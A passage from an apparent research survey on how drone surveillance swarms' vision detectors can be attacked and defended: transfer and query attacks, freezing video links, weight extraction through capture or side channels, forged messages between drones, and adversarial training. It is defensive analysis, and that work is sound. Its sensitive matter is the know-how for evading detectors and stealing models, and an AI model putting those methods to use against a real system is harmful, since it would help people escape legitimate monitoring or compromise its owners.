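None of these transfer tests used a video anomaly detector. Most object detectors learn what a person or a car looks like, and different laboratories largely agree on that. What counts as abnormal depends more on the owner's videos, so attacks developed on a substitute trained on other footage may transfer less well. But many anomaly detectors use the same few public feature extractors, which should help attacks transfer. Testing attacks across two separately trained anomaly detectors would require few resources and resolve much of this uncertainty.

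### With outputs only

Nafez and colleagues attacked FrameShield, their hardened anomaly detector, with NES and Bandit, two methods that estimate the gradient from a detector's scores. They compared the results with those of PGD, which uses the detector's weights.

| Test videos | AUROC without attack | NES, outputs only | Bandit, outputs only | PGD, full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAD (road traffic) | 85.1% | 84.2% | 83.5% | 77.2% |
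| UCF-Crime | 80.2% | 79.8% | 79.3% | 78.7% |
| MSAD | 78.9% | 78.4% | 77.9% | 76.2% |

On TAD, the attack with full access reduced the detector's performance by 7.9 percentage points, and the better of the two other attacks reduced it by 1.6. On the abnormal videos alone, the AUROC fell from 50.9% to 30.0% with full access and to 43.9% with outputs only. On UCF-Crime, Bandit did more than half as much damage as PGD, but both did too little for the comparison to be informative.

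These figures are encouraging for FrameShield users, but we can infer almost nothing from them about ordinary detectors, because Nafez and colleagues didn't run the two methods on one. In Shumilin's tests on ordinary violence classifiers, an attack that used only the labels succeeded on up to 77% of images, so an unhardened network may well be vulnerable to query-based attacks.

The harder problem for this attacker is getting any outputs from somebody else's swarm. An attacker who buys the same product can test patterns on it in a field, without knowing how to reverse-engineer software. Xie and colleagues did much the same when they flew three purchased drones against several umbrellas until one umbrella worked. This doesn't work if a police force trains its own detector and the manufacturer doesn't sell it to anyone else.

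### With no knowledge at all

An attacker can cover part of an object without knowing anything about the network. Shrestha and colleagues included patches of random noise as a control, and these lowered the detectors' precision by 37% on average, compared with 80% for the computed patches. The results varied with the object. For trucks, random noise cut the small network's average precision from 0.46 to 0.14, so a computed patch could lower it only slightly further. For people, random noise cut it from 0.68 to 0.53, while the computed patch cut it to 0.03. Knowledge of the network therefore made the most difference for people, who matter most to a swarm that looks for violence.

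Patches made for a different purpose were even less effective. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested five object detectors against patches that weren't optimised for attacking detectors, and the patches lowered mean average precision by 3.0 to 4.4 points. Adding ordinary image noise did far more harm. For YOLO-v8, the patch alone lowered the score from 36.7 to 33.4, and adding noise lowered it further to 15.9.

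A pattern copied from an old paper may also work poorly against a newer network. Quaranta (2025), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, tried published patches on newer YOLO networks and found that they had a limited effect. He was trying to hide drones from detectors on the ground, so the objects were different, but the finding is consistent with the other transfer results.

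An attacker can also disrupt the video feed instead of attacking the network itself. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks Against Video Anomaly Detection Systems*, Mumcu, Doshi and Yilmaz (2022) disturbed the wireless connection of a home security camera, which made the video slow down, freeze, lose resolution and, once the connection recovered, speed up to catch up. They then reproduced these effects in recorded test videos and ran three anomaly detectors on them.

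A disturbance of 500 frames, about 17 seconds, lowered the AUROC of the three detectors on one dataset from 85.0% to 68.4%, from 88.5% to 74.0% and from 88.7% to 77.0%. Two of these detectors predict each frame from the previous ones and treat a bad prediction as a sign of something abnormal. Jerky or blurred video is hard to predict, so it causes false alarms. A frozen picture is very easy to predict, and when Mumcu and colleagues froze one test video during the abnormal event, the detector's measurements showed no trace of the event.

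To freeze the video, the attacker needed good timing but not the network's architecture, weights or outputs. This makes freezing a serious alternative to computed patterns, at least where the drone sends its video by radio to a computer elsewhere, as in *Eye in the Sky* and the woodland swarm. An operator would see the picture freeze, but Mumcu and colleagues point out that this looks like an ordinary connection problem. If several drones showed the event, the attacker would have to freeze the video from each of them. A network on board a drone can analyse that drone's video without the radio link, but the drone then carries the weights.

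### How a network leaks

Some of the model is public from the start. All the networks in the drone-picture study used a published architecture, and half of them began with published weights. Further training changes those weights, so a downloaded copy differs from the finished detector, but it can be a good starting point for a substitute.

Xie and colleagues assume that an attacker who wants full access finds out which drone the target uses, buys one and extracts the tracker from it. They call this feasible and cite research on recovering neural networks from compiled programs, but they didn't do it themselves and computed all their patterns on public trackers. How much work the extraction would take on a current commercial drone is an open question.

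An attacker who captures a drone gets the owner's version of the network, including any training the owner has added. Xie and colleagues list reverse engineering among the reasons to capture a drone, and they demonstrated a capture by drawing in a DJI Mini 4 Pro with the umbrella and firing a net over it. Once someone has got past the protection, there is little data to copy. At four bytes per weight, the small YOLOv5 network takes up about 29 megabytes and the large one about 186, so an insider could carry either on a memory stick.

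An attacker may also be able to identify a network from the electromagnetic radiation of the chip running it. The radiation changes with the calculation, and a sensor close to the chip can record those changes. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, ran 15 popular image networks on a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer, and could easily tell from the radiation which one was running. Xie and colleagues used a newer board from the same series to run the tracker on the drone they built.

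Recognising one of 15 known networks is much easier than working out an unfamiliar one. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) had already made some progress on the harder task by recovering details of a network's structure from the magnetic signal of a graphics processor. *BarraCUDA* (2023) reports that small graphics processors also leak the network's weights. All of these methods require measuring a working chip at close range, which is realistic in a laboratory with a purchased or captured drone but hardly possible during flight.

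### What secrecy can delay

Keeping the network secret makes attacks harder because the attacker can't compute the exact gradient or test the attack on the network beforehand. Judging from the umbrella tests, secrecy may help most against an attacker who wants to control precisely what a drone does. It did very little against an attacker who only wanted cars to go undetected and had the right architecture and training pictures.

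Retraining the network after its weights have leaked may do little to protect its owner. In the drone-picture study, new weights with the same architecture and training data weakened the attack by only 2.4 percentage points. If surveillance detectors behave the same way, retraining would be expensive and old patterns would still work almost as well as before. Changing the architecture would probably help more, judging by the drop between detector families.

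If the weights are stored encrypted, someone who copies the memory of a crashed drone can't read them unless the key is in the same memory. But the drone has to decrypt the weights to use them. The owner can send the key by radio before each flight and have the drone erase it on landing. This protects the weights if the drone loses power, but gives less protection if someone captures the drone with its computer still running.

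Protected hardware closes part of this gap by decrypting the weights and running the network in an area of the chip that other programs can't read. Someone who breaks into the drone's ordinary software still can't copy the weights. But the calculation uses power and gives off radiation, which may reveal them to an attacker who can measure either. *BarraCUDA* cites both an attack on an encrypted neural network chip and a chip designed to mask its power use. Any particular product may not keep its weights safe for the life of the drone.

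Neither measure stops someone who has a working drone from showing it pictures and watching how it reacts. With enough time, they can use those reactions to test patterns or to train a substitute model that produces the same outputs. Rate limits, which slow down queries to an online service, are easier to get around when the attacker has the machine. The swarm's operator can run the detector on a server so that lost drones don't contain a copy, but then the swarm relies on the video link that Mumcu and colleagues showed how to exploit.

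Protecting the weights can be useful even if it only delays the attacker. If extracting them takes three months, the delay is long enough for a swarm guarding a three-day summit. For a swarm that patrols the same city for years, it is safer to follow Kerckhoffs's advice and plan for the leak. The owner can also measure how much secrecy helps by having two teams attack the detector, one with its weights and the other with only a substitute network trained on different videos. If both teams hide nearly the same number of events, money spent on protecting the weights would be better spent elsewhere.

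## Whether cooperation between drones contains an attack or spreads it

After an attack misleads one drone, the rest of the swarm may outvote it or repeat its mistake. The outcome depends mainly on what the drones send one another, how they combine it and whether they all run the same network. Most experiments on this question simulate self-driving cars that pool data from laser scanners. The work on drones consists of simulations without camera images, plus a few small flight tests.

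### Images, features or verdicts

Collaborative perception means that several machines pool their sensor data to form one picture of a scene. *Among Us* (Fang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) sorts such systems by what the members send: raw sensor data, features (intermediate numbers from inside a neural network), or finished results. In a surveillance swarm, the raw data would be images and the results would be verdicts such as "fight at this corner".

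When drones share images, the receiving computer does the analysis. Someone who controls one of the drones can edit its video before sending it, with the precision of a digital attack, or replay ten quiet minutes from the day before. The damage stays within one stream if the computer scores each video separately, but if it merges the images, as in the woodland swarm, one false image out of five can shift the visibility of a point by 20 percentage points. Suppose leaves hide a person from all but two drones, giving the person a score of 40%, and a captured drone marks an empty spot, giving it 20%. The person's score would then be exactly twice the second best, and the woodland drones need a larger lead to close in.

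Images take up a lot of radio capacity, whereas features compress well. When drones share features, each one runs the first layers of the network on its own images and sends the result. The receiver merges everyone's features and runs the remaining layers. A false contribution therefore enters in the middle of the receiver's network, and an attacker can compute it much as PGD computes changes to pixels:

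maximise L( f(M₀, Mₐ + δ, M_others), y ), with no part of δ larger than Δ.

M₀ stands for the receiver's own features, Mₐ for the attacker's and M_others for those of the other members. f stands for the remaining layers, L for the loss and y for the correct result. An attacker who doesn't know y can replace it with what the receiver would have detected alone.

In simulations with cars, Tao and colleagues found that a basic attack of this type always succeeded against undefended receivers and lowered average precision by 62.7 percentage points. An operator would hardly be helped by looking at the features, since *CP-Guard+* (2025) found that altered features were almost identical to normal ones.

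An attacker who captures a drone can make it send false verdicts without knowing anything about neural networks. The drone can report a fight that isn't happening or stay silent about one that is, but it has only one vote, and an operator can read and log what it sends. Silence is harder to interpret because the drone may have been looking elsewhere. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) has each member declare which places it can see, and treats its silence as evidence that an object is absent only if it claimed to see that place. A captured drone could lie about what it can see, so the receiver would need an independent way to check the drone's position and camera direction.

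All these forgeries require the attacker to control a drone in the swarm, but a pattern printed on the ground doesn't, because every drone still sends exactly what its camera recorded or its network computed.

### Why one captured drone can expose every network

A feature's meaning depends on the network that produces it. Training adjusts the early and late layers together, so the late layers learn to use whatever the early ones produce. In one network, the 17th number for a spot in the image might rise when somebody lifts an arm, while in another with the same architecture but different starting weights, it might respond to shadows. A drone that merged the two networks' features would treat shadows as raised arms.

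Cars that pool features therefore usually share one set of weights, so capturing one car exposes the network that all the others use. For this reason, Fang and colleagues test their defence against an attacker with full access, and *CP-uniGuard* (2025) also assumes such an attacker.

In a camera swarm, the attacker could use these weights to produce false features and to prepare printed patterns against drones they had never touched.

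Drones that share only verdicts avoid this problem. If drones pool features instead, a designer could train a converter between two networks, but would have to retrain it whenever either network changed.

### A vote among five drones

An invented example shows how much depends on whether the drones share a network. Five drones watch the same event, and the swarm raises the alarm if at least three of them report it. Each drone misses the event with probability m, and one drone's miss makes another's no more likely. The majority then misses the event with probability

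P = 10m³(1 − m)² + 5m⁴(1 − m) + m⁵.

Without an attack, each drone is wrong 10% of the time (m) and the majority vote is wrong only 0.9% of the time (P), because voting reduces errors when each drone is usually right. If an attack on the shared network raises m to 80%, P rises to 94%, since most drones are now likely to be wrong and the vote follows the majority.

Now suppose the attacker knows the network of only one drone, and the other four run different ones. The first drone misses 80% of events. The others miss 20%, because part of the attack transfers to them. The majority can miss the event in two ways:

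- The attacked drone misses it (80%), and so do at least two of the other four (18.1%). This happens in 14.5% of cases.
- The attacked drone reports it (20%), but at least three of the other four miss it (2.7%). This happens in 0.5% of cases.

Using different networks cuts the share of missed events from 94% to 15%, but the benefit depends on how well the attack transfers between them. If the other four drones each missed half of all events, the majority vote would miss 61%.

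The owner can also change how many drones must agree. To compare the rules, suppose that each drone gives a false alarm in 2% of minutes.

| | One drone is enough | Two must agree | Three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed events, no attack | 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| Missed events, attack on a network all five share | 33% | 74% | 94% |
| Missed events, attack on one drone's network | 0.13% | 2.2% | 15% |
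| False alarms, no attack | About 6 an hour | One every 4 hours | One every 9 days |

If one drone's report is enough to raise an alarm, the operator gets a false alarm every ten minutes or so, and someone who controls one drone can cause one at will. Under majority rule, that person can cause a false alarm only if two of the other four drones are wrong in the same minute, which happens in 0.23% of minutes. Requiring reports from two drones looks like a good compromise when the drones use different networks, but if all five share a network, this rule still misses 74% of events.

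Captured drones that keep silent do less damage than an attack on a shared network. With one of the five drones silent, a majority vote misses 5.2% of events; with two silent it misses 27%, and with three it misses all of them. If one report is enough for an alarm, the swarm misses only 1% of events even with three drones silent.

### Drones that fail together

Real drones don't make mistakes independently. All five see less in the dark or in smoke, and the same people block the view of drones on the same side of a crowd. Drones with the same network also share its weaknesses. Even different networks may have been trained on the same videos or use the same public feature extractor.

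Suppose conditions are bad in 5% of events, and each drone then misses the event 90% of the time. Each drone misses 5.8% of all other events, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. The majority now misses 5.1% of events instead of 0.9%, even without an attack.

During an attack, the effect of correlated errors depends on how many reports are needed to raise an alarm. If a pattern fools all five drones 80% of the time and none of them otherwise, a majority vote misses 80% of events, compared with 94% if the errors were independent. If one report is enough, the swarm also misses 80%, compared with 33% for independent errors. Correlated errors therefore do the most harm when the owner relies on at least one drone noticing the event.

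Using different networks removes only one reason why drones fail together, and the owner has to train and maintain several detectors. If the best available detector is much better than the second best, replacing it on some drones also makes those drones miss more events when there is no attack. To find out whether using different networks is worthwhile, an owner could run them on the same attacked videos and count how often several miss the same event, since separate miss rates don't show how often the networks fail together.

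### Checking the team's result against one's own

Fang and colleagues designed ROBOSAC, a defence for teams in which some members send false features. It assumes that teammates should add to what a car detects by itself without contradicting it. The receiving car runs the detector on its own data, then runs it again after merging in features from some randomly chosen teammates. If the two results are similar enough, the car uses the merged one. Otherwise it picks teammates again, and if every attempt fails, it uses only its own data.

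If a share η of the teammates are attackers and the car picks s teammates each time, then N attempts produce at least one group without an attacker with probability

p = 1 − [1 − (1 − η)ˢ]ᴺ.

With 20% attackers and groups of five, 12 attempts are enough for a 99% chance of finding a group without attackers. The car doesn't need to know the share of attackers, because it can start by trusting everyone and try smaller groups whenever the results disagree.

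The formula is less accurate for small teams than for large ones because it ignores that each pick changes who is left. In a swarm of six, each drone has five teammates. If one of them is an attacker, a random group of four teammates excludes the attacker 20% of the time, but the formula gives 41%. Only five such groups exist, though, so a drone could try them all.

A more serious problem is that the receiver can check only what it can see. A drone behind a building cannot see a fight that a teammate reports. A strict check would reject that report even though it is true, while a lenient check might let false reports through. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*, call this a verification asymmetry, because the receiver is least able to check the most useful messages.

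The check also only compares the drones' results with one another, so it passes if a patterned jacket hides a fight from both the receiving drone and its teammates. Consensus defences can therefore help against a captured drone that sends false data, but not against a pattern that fools most of the swarm.

### False objects where nobody can check

Tao and colleagues tested four defences on simulated cars, with three to five cars per scene. ROBOSAC, CP-Guard and GCP look for results that differ too much from the receiving car's own. With CAD, the cars also exchange maps that mark each part of the road as free, occupied or unknown. The table gives the share of attacks that each defence succeeded against.

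| Attack | ROBOSAC | CP-Guard | GCP | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic change to the features | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False object, earlier targeted attack | 12.0% | 18.1% | 12.2% | 83.5% |
| False object, new adaptive attack | 14.8% | 17.2% | 13.0% | 32.0% |
| Hidden object, earlier targeted attack | 14.2% | 21.4% | 15.0% | 90.1% |
| Hidden object, new adaptive attack | 12.2% | 21.3% | 14.2% | 78.2% |

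The first three defences stopped only the basic attack, which changes the result enough to be easily noticed. They already failed against the earlier targeted attack, which changes a small area, and they did about as badly against the new one. The new attack's main success was against CAD, whose exchanged maps reveal the honest cars' blind spots.

The attack did much better at inventing objects than at hiding them, because the attacker can choose where to put a false object but not where a real one is. When the attacker could place a false object anywhere within 50 metres, the CAD defence succeeded in 14.8% of cases, compared with 40.2% when the limit was 15 metres. Someone who wants to hide a particular fight from a drone swarm has the same disadvantage, because they can't choose where it happens.

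Keeping up the deception is also harder. When the attack lasted three frames, or about 0.3 seconds, CAD's success rate rose from 32.0% to 63.2% for false objects and from 78.2% to 84.2% for hidden ones. At the same rate, a 20-second fight would last 200 frames. Tao and colleagues also say the attack has less opportunity when the honest cars' views cover more of the scene. A swarm gathered around one event should have fewer blind spots than cars spread along a road, so these results are somewhat encouraging for drones that exchange maps of what they can see.

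Attackers are harder to catch when they work together. MADE, the defence in *Malicious Agent Detection for Robust Multi-Agent Collaborative Perception* (2023), checks each teammate separately. According to the paper, attackers who compute their false features jointly can divide the damage so that no single contribution looks bad enough to reject.

Lin and colleagues' results also weaken the case for using different networks. Their earlier attack, Pretend Benign, leaves the features unchanged where the receiver can check them and alters them elsewhere. It needed the receiver's weights and transferred poorly to cars whose feature extractors had a different design. The new version computes the changes on several different networks at once, so that they would also work on a network outside that group. The attacker sees only the features, positions and timestamps that the cars exchange, not the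 receiver's weights or output.

The fast version of this attack got past ROBOSAC at rates close to 100% in tests on simulated and real driving data. It computed each false message in less than 56 milliseconds, fast enough for a system that runs ten times a second. These rates are how often ROBOSAC accepted the malicious car, but an accepted message doesn't always make the receiver miss something. The attack also needs features in a compatible format, so the results don't show that it would work against drones that run different networks and exchange only verdicts.

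The same researchers propose a defence called STTrust, which compares each message with earlier frames and tracks how trustworthy each sender has been. It looks for objects that suddenly appear, jump or vanish, and it detected over 90% of these attacks. A surveillance swarm would have to adapt it carefully, because a real fight can also start suddenly, and the first drone to report one may be the only one with a clear view.

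### Honest drones that copy false reports

A drone that sends false information to its swarm is called Byzantine, whether someone has hacked, captured or deceived it. In *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 500 drones that had to decide whether a target was present. Each drone was wrong 10% of the time and exchanged reports with ten neighbours. Malicious drones reversed their reports with a fixed probability. Honest drones gradually copied their neighbours' behaviour, so an honest drone surrounded by false reports could start to report the opposite of what it had sensed.

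When there was one malicious drone for every two honest ones and the malicious drones always reversed their reports, about 69% of the honest drones ended up misreporting. In tests where the malicious drones reversed 80% of their reports, accuracy collapsed in about two rounds, and the majority was right less than 0.3% of the time. Two methods that give more weight to drones with a good record failed almost as badly. They measured that record by agreement with the swarm's decision, and so rewarded the drones that were wrong.

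The copying did more harm than the false reports. Before copying, about 300 of the 333 honest drones would report correctly. Roughly 17 of the 167 malicious drones would too, because they had sensed the wrong answer and reversed it. That makes about 317 correct reports out of 500, enough for the majority to be right.

In Ren and colleagues' simulation, malicious drones that reverse more than half of their reports mislead most of the honest drones, however few malicious drones there are. But the model is unusually fragile. Drones copy their neighbours' verdicts, and even without any malicious drones this makes half of the honest ones misreport, so the majority vote becomes no better than a guess. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that this is a feature of their model and not of consensus methods in general. The simulation is a good reason not to let drones revise their verdicts to match their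 neighbours', but a poor guide to how much damage a few hacked drones would do in another kind of swarm.

Their own defence predicts how misreporting spreads and corrects for it, which kept accuracy above 99%. The receiver must estimate how many drones are malicious and how often they reverse their reports, but errors of 20% in these estimates did little harm. In the model, malicious drones reverse their reports at a constant rate, so an attacker who varied the rate might do better. A simpler precaution would be for each drone to send its verdict to the operator before it receives any other drone's.

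Malicious drones may also behave well at first. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, propose trust scores that rise slowly with good behaviour and fall sharply after misbehaviour. The swarm's manager mixes test tasks, such as flying quickly to a given place, with the real ones and measures each drone's delay and accuracy. The simulation of 500 drones, a fifth of them insiders, measures the overhead of the whole defence, but not how many insiders the scores catch. For a camera swarm, the tasks would also have to test vision, because a captured drone could fly perfectly and send false reports only about its video, and a drone misled by a printed pattern would pass any flying test.

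### Mistakes that spread through movement

Drones can also mislead one another without exchanging reports, if they steer by their neighbours' positions. In *Adversarial Impacts on Autonomous Decentralized Lightweight Swarms*, Wolf, Cooley and Borowczak (2020) simulated machines that circle a target and spread out evenly by moving away from their nearest neighbour. Intruders joined the circle and made the defenders move aside to open a gap. Two intruders opened 23.5% of the circle when there were 8 defenders, but only 6.5% when there were 64.

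Larger swarms were therefore harder to break open, partly because more defenders leave smaller gaps even without intruders. Eight evenly spaced defenders leave gaps of 12.5%, which the intruders roughly doubled. With 64 defenders, the gaps are normally about 1.6%, and the intruders made them four times as wide. When the defenders gave more weight to spreading out than to keeping their distance from the target, the intruders never opened a gap. The simulation involved no cameras or neural networks.

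In *One Shot All Kill*, Lee, Kim and colleagues tried to disrupt a whole swarm through one drone by aiming electromagnetic interference at that drone's motion sensors. Their short interim report covers simulations and small real drones, but gives no figures for how often the attack worked.

*Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception* (Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani, 2025) reports the closest flight experiment to an attack on a swarm's vision. It used only two small quadrotors, flying 0.9 metres apart. Each drone used a neural network to find a ground robot, estimated its own position from that landmark and sent the estimate to the other drone. In a series of flights, the researchers made one drone's network mistake the ground robot for an aeroplane in a chosen share of attempts.

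| Share of attempts in which the attacked drone lost the landmark | Average error in the drones' relative position |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06 m |
| 40% | 0.09 m |
| 80% | 0.10 m |
| 95% | 0.62 m |

The damage stayed small up to 80%, because the software filled the gaps by estimating how far the drone had moved since it last found the landmark. At 95% these estimates were no longer good enough, and the attacked drone hovered for long periods while the formation drifted apart. In a second series, in which the drone lost the landmark for longer at a time, the error at 95% was only 0.32 metres. Each setting was flown only once, so these differences may be partly due to chance.

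The researchers also added ten false boxes around the landmark, which raised the error to as much as 0.25 metres and slowed the computer down. In all these flights, they inserted the mistakes by hand instead of computing an image or pattern that would cause them. The experiment therefore measures the effects of a successful attack, but not how easily an attack would succeed. An error of 0.6 metres would hardly change the view of cameras watching a street from 20 metres up, but it could make two drones collide if they are meant to fly 0.9 metres apart.

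## Defences inside the vision model

Voting among the drones fails when a pattern fools most of them at once, so each network needs some resistance of its own. Most researchers try to build this resistance by attacking the network during training. Others run the finished network many times on altered copies of each frame, which can provide a mathematical guarantee but takes far more computing.

### Training on attacks

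Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after an attacker has altered those images. Mądry and colleagues wrote this in 2017 as a min-max problem:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε) L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here E is the average over the training set, and the other symbols mean the same as in the attack formulas. The maximum is the attack, the change δ that raises the loss L most without changing any pixel value by more than ε. The minimum is the training, which looks for the weights with the lowest average loss under attack. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so the software alternates between the two parts:

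1. It takes a small batch of training images.
2. It runs PGD on each image against the network's current weights, often for about ten rounds.
3. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.
4. It moves on to the next batch and computes new attacks, because the old ones targeted weights that have since changed.

A round of PGD takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so a training step that includes ten rounds takes roughly eleven times as much.

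The hypothetical linear detector helps to explain why adversarial training works and why it can weaken detection when there is no attack. An attack of half a brightness step lowers the violent scene's logit from 2 to −0.95. The size of this drop depends on the sum of all the weights, ignoring their signs, so even weights that hardly help to recognise violence add to it. Suppose half of the weights together contribute only 0.4 to the logit, and adversarial training sets them to zero. Without an attack, the logit is now 1.6 and the score 0.83, a little lower than the original 0.88. The attack can now lower the logit by only 1.48, which leaves the score at 0.53, and the alarm still sounds.

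Early work on drones left out the fourth step. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Learning-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2022), Tian and colleagues attacked DroNet, a public network that takes a camera image and outputs a steering angle and a probability of collision. The attacker knew the weights and altered the images over the drone's Wi-Fi link. The stronger of the two attacks searched for the smallest image change that shifted the network's output by a chosen amount.

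Marcello (2025) reproduces the results in seminar slides of the same title. With a required shift of 0.25, the attack succeeded on 99.93% of images before adversarial training and 97.61% afterwards. Training time rose from 4.1 to 16.5 hours. According to the slides, Tian and colleagues computed the adversarial images on the original network and then retrained it on them. The attack in the final test could exploit the new weights, but none of the training images had been computed from those weights.

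The success rate may also not reflect some progress. The attack had no fixed limit on how much it could change the image, so it could overcome a more resistant network by changing the image more, and the result would still count as a success. Even when an attack succeeds, the attacker can't choose where the drone goes, because attacks of this type only push the output away from the correct value, as Hanfeld and colleagues point out.

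### Labels for every stretch of video

Adversarial training needs a correct label for everything the attacker may alter. Most video anomaly detectors are trained on labels for whole videos, and an attack on a video's highest score changes only one frame at a time. Training on such attacks therefore makes the network robust mainly to changes in the frames that already scored highest. Nafez and colleagues trained a detector this way. Under PGD attack, its AUROC was worse than guessing on three datasets: 26.1% on TAD, 37.1% on ShanghaiTech and 26.6% on MSAD.

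They also applied adversarial training to four published detectors, which then scored between 14.2% and 23.1% under attack. Two of these, RTFM and VAD-CLIP, use a pretrained feature extractor whose weights stay fixed, so the training can't repair the extractor, which the attack reaches first. An owner who has built a detector on a public extractor would probably have to retrain the extractor too.

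FrameShield, a defence developed by Nafez and colleagues, retrains the whole network using a label for every chunk of 16 frames. The researchers label every chunk of a normal video "normal". For abnormal videos, they first train a detector in the usual way, then label a chunk "abnormal" if the detector scores it above 0.5.

Some of these provisional labels are wrong, and adversarial training makes the errors worse. Suppose a chunk containing a fight is labelled "normal". To raise the chunk's anomaly score, the training attack exaggerates whatever looks like fighting. The next training step teaches the network that this exaggerated fight is normal.

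To counter the errors, Nafez and colleagues add synthetic anomalies whose labels are certain to be right. The software takes consecutive frames from a normal video and finds a prominent object with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influence a classifier. It heavily distorts a rectangle around the object and moves the rectangle along a curved path from frame to frame, with new distortions each time. The result looks nothing like a real anomaly such as a burglary, but the labels are reliable because they mark exactly the frames that the software altered.

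The network needs both kinds of label. On the abnormal videos of UCF-Crime, the AUROC under attack was 15.4% with provisional labels alone, 39.4% with synthetic anomalies alone and 53.4% with both. The distorted rectangle also needs to move. When it stayed in one place, the overall AUROC under attack on TAD was 53.2%, compared with 77.2% for the full method.

### What FrameShield achieves and what it costs

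The table compares FrameShield with the best of the seven undefended detectors on each collection. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks, which Nafez and colleagues adapted to anomaly scores and ran on three of the collections.

| Test videos | Best undefended detector, no attack | FrameShield, no attack | FrameShield, PGD | FrameShield, AutoAttack | FrameShield on abnormal videos only, no attack / PGD |
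|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Ped2 | 98.7% | 97.1% | 81.3% | – | 94.3% / 91.3% |
| ShanghaiTech | 98.1% | 89.5% | 87.1% | – | 62.3% / 61.9% |
| TAD | 92.9% | 85.1% | 77.2% | 73.1% | 50.9% / 30.0% |
| UCF-Crime | 88.0% | 80.2% | 78.7% | 72.1% | 60.1% / 53.4% |
| MSAD | 86.8% | 78.9% | 76.2% | 74.7% | 64.4% / 60.2% |

The undefended detectors scored 12.1% or less on every collection under PGD, so this is a large improvement. But FrameShield is less accurate on flights when nobody attacks. On UCF-Crime, it ranks a normal frame above an abnormal one in about 20 pairs out of 100, compared with 12 for the best undefended detector. Most of the difference comes from the hardening, because the same network scored 87.8% when the researchers trained it without attacks. Hardening commonly reduces accuracy in this way. Nafez and colleagues cite the image classifier ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell from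 75.8% to 65.8% in its hardened version.

The last column is more worrying for a surveillance swarm, which has to notice when a quiet street turns violent. On the abnormal videos of TAD, FrameShield does no better than guessing even without an attack. Under attack, the frames that show the accident score lower than the ordinary frames around them in 70% of pairs.

These results also depend on the threshold for the provisional labels, and choosing it by overall AUROC alone can lead to a worse setting. When Nafez and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, the AUROC under attack on ShanghaiTech rose from 87.1% to 89.3% overall, but fell from 61.9% to 21.7% on the abnormal videos.

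FrameShield resists only very small changes. To see whether it could be trained on larger ones, Nafez and colleagues trained it on ShanghaiTech with the true label of every frame and varied the training budget, keeping the test attack at half a brightness step. With a training budget of half a step, it scored 95.4% without an attack and 90.1% under attack. With a budget of one step, the scores fell to 68.1% and 26.1%, and with two steps to 63.4% and 23.9%. In a separate experiment with weak labels, they raised the budget gradually from 0.1 to 2 steps during training, which avoided the collapse but did not clearly improve robustness. Larger budgets may therefore be possible, but nobody has yet shown a useful result with them.

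A model that resists one kind of change may not resist another. The budgets so far limit each pixel value separately. An L2 budget instead limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels. With an L2 budget of 64/255, FrameShield's score on TAD fell to 65.8%. If the attacker spread that budget evenly over one frame, each value could change by less than a fifth of a brightness step. Nafez and colleagues didn't test printed patches, which are far more concentrated changes.

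### When a failed attack proves little

PGD can fail because the network is robust, but also because the gradient is useless. Suppose somebody multiplies every weight of the linear detector by 50. Its decisions stay the same, since each logit keeps its sign. But the violent scene's logit rises from 2 to 100, which puts its score so close to 1 that a computer using ordinary precision rounds it to exactly 1. The computed gradient of the score is then zero for every pixel, so PGD leaves the image unchanged and the detector seems immune. But the half-step change from the worked example still stops the alarm, and the attacker can find it by computing the gradient of the logit instead.

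Researchers call this a masked or obfuscated gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine new defences and found that seven relied on the effect. Its attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. If a defence includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding the pixel values, the attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a defence changes the image at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, as in EOT.

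Their paper also lists three warning signs for testers: an attack without gradients does more damage than PGD, one large step works better than many small ones, or some images resist even an attack that can change them without limit.

The second defence that Tian and colleagues tried on DroNet, defensive distillation, fits this pattern. It trains a new network to imitate the first, to get smoother outputs and smaller gradients. For a required shift of 0.25, the attack's success rate dropped from 99.93% to 61.24% at the best setting, but only to 96.71% and 82.88% at two others. The attack could change the image without limit, so it should have succeeded nearly every time. But it took a fixed number of steps, and if their length depended on the gradient, smaller gradients would have made them shorter. The 61.24% may therefore only mean that the attack stopped too early. Carlini and Wagner had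 already broken defensive distillation for image classifiers in 2017.

FrameShield passes one of these checks, because the two attacks that estimate the gradient from outputs did less damage than PGD. But AutoAttack lowered the UCF-Crime score by 6.6 points more than PGD, and a third method, A³, lowered it slightly further, to 71.5%. PGD missed some weaknesses even with 1,000 rounds, and a better attack might find more. FrameShield's developers ran all of these tests.

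Researchers now routinely test defences with adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, but this is still hard to do well. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences against patches that hide pedestrians. Adaptive attacks got past many of them. They easily bypassed SAC, which uses a second network to find and remove patches, but PAD held up well.

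Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's success to its large segmentation model, which makes the gradient hard to use. They attribute the resistance of another defence, DIFFender, to its randomness. After the experience of 2018, neither explanation is reassuring, because a more patient attacker may get around both obstacles. Zheng and colleagues have a better argument for Zmask and Jedi, which look for properties that a patch needs to work. An attacker who removes those properties to avoid detection also weakens the patch.

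### Hardening a detector that looks down

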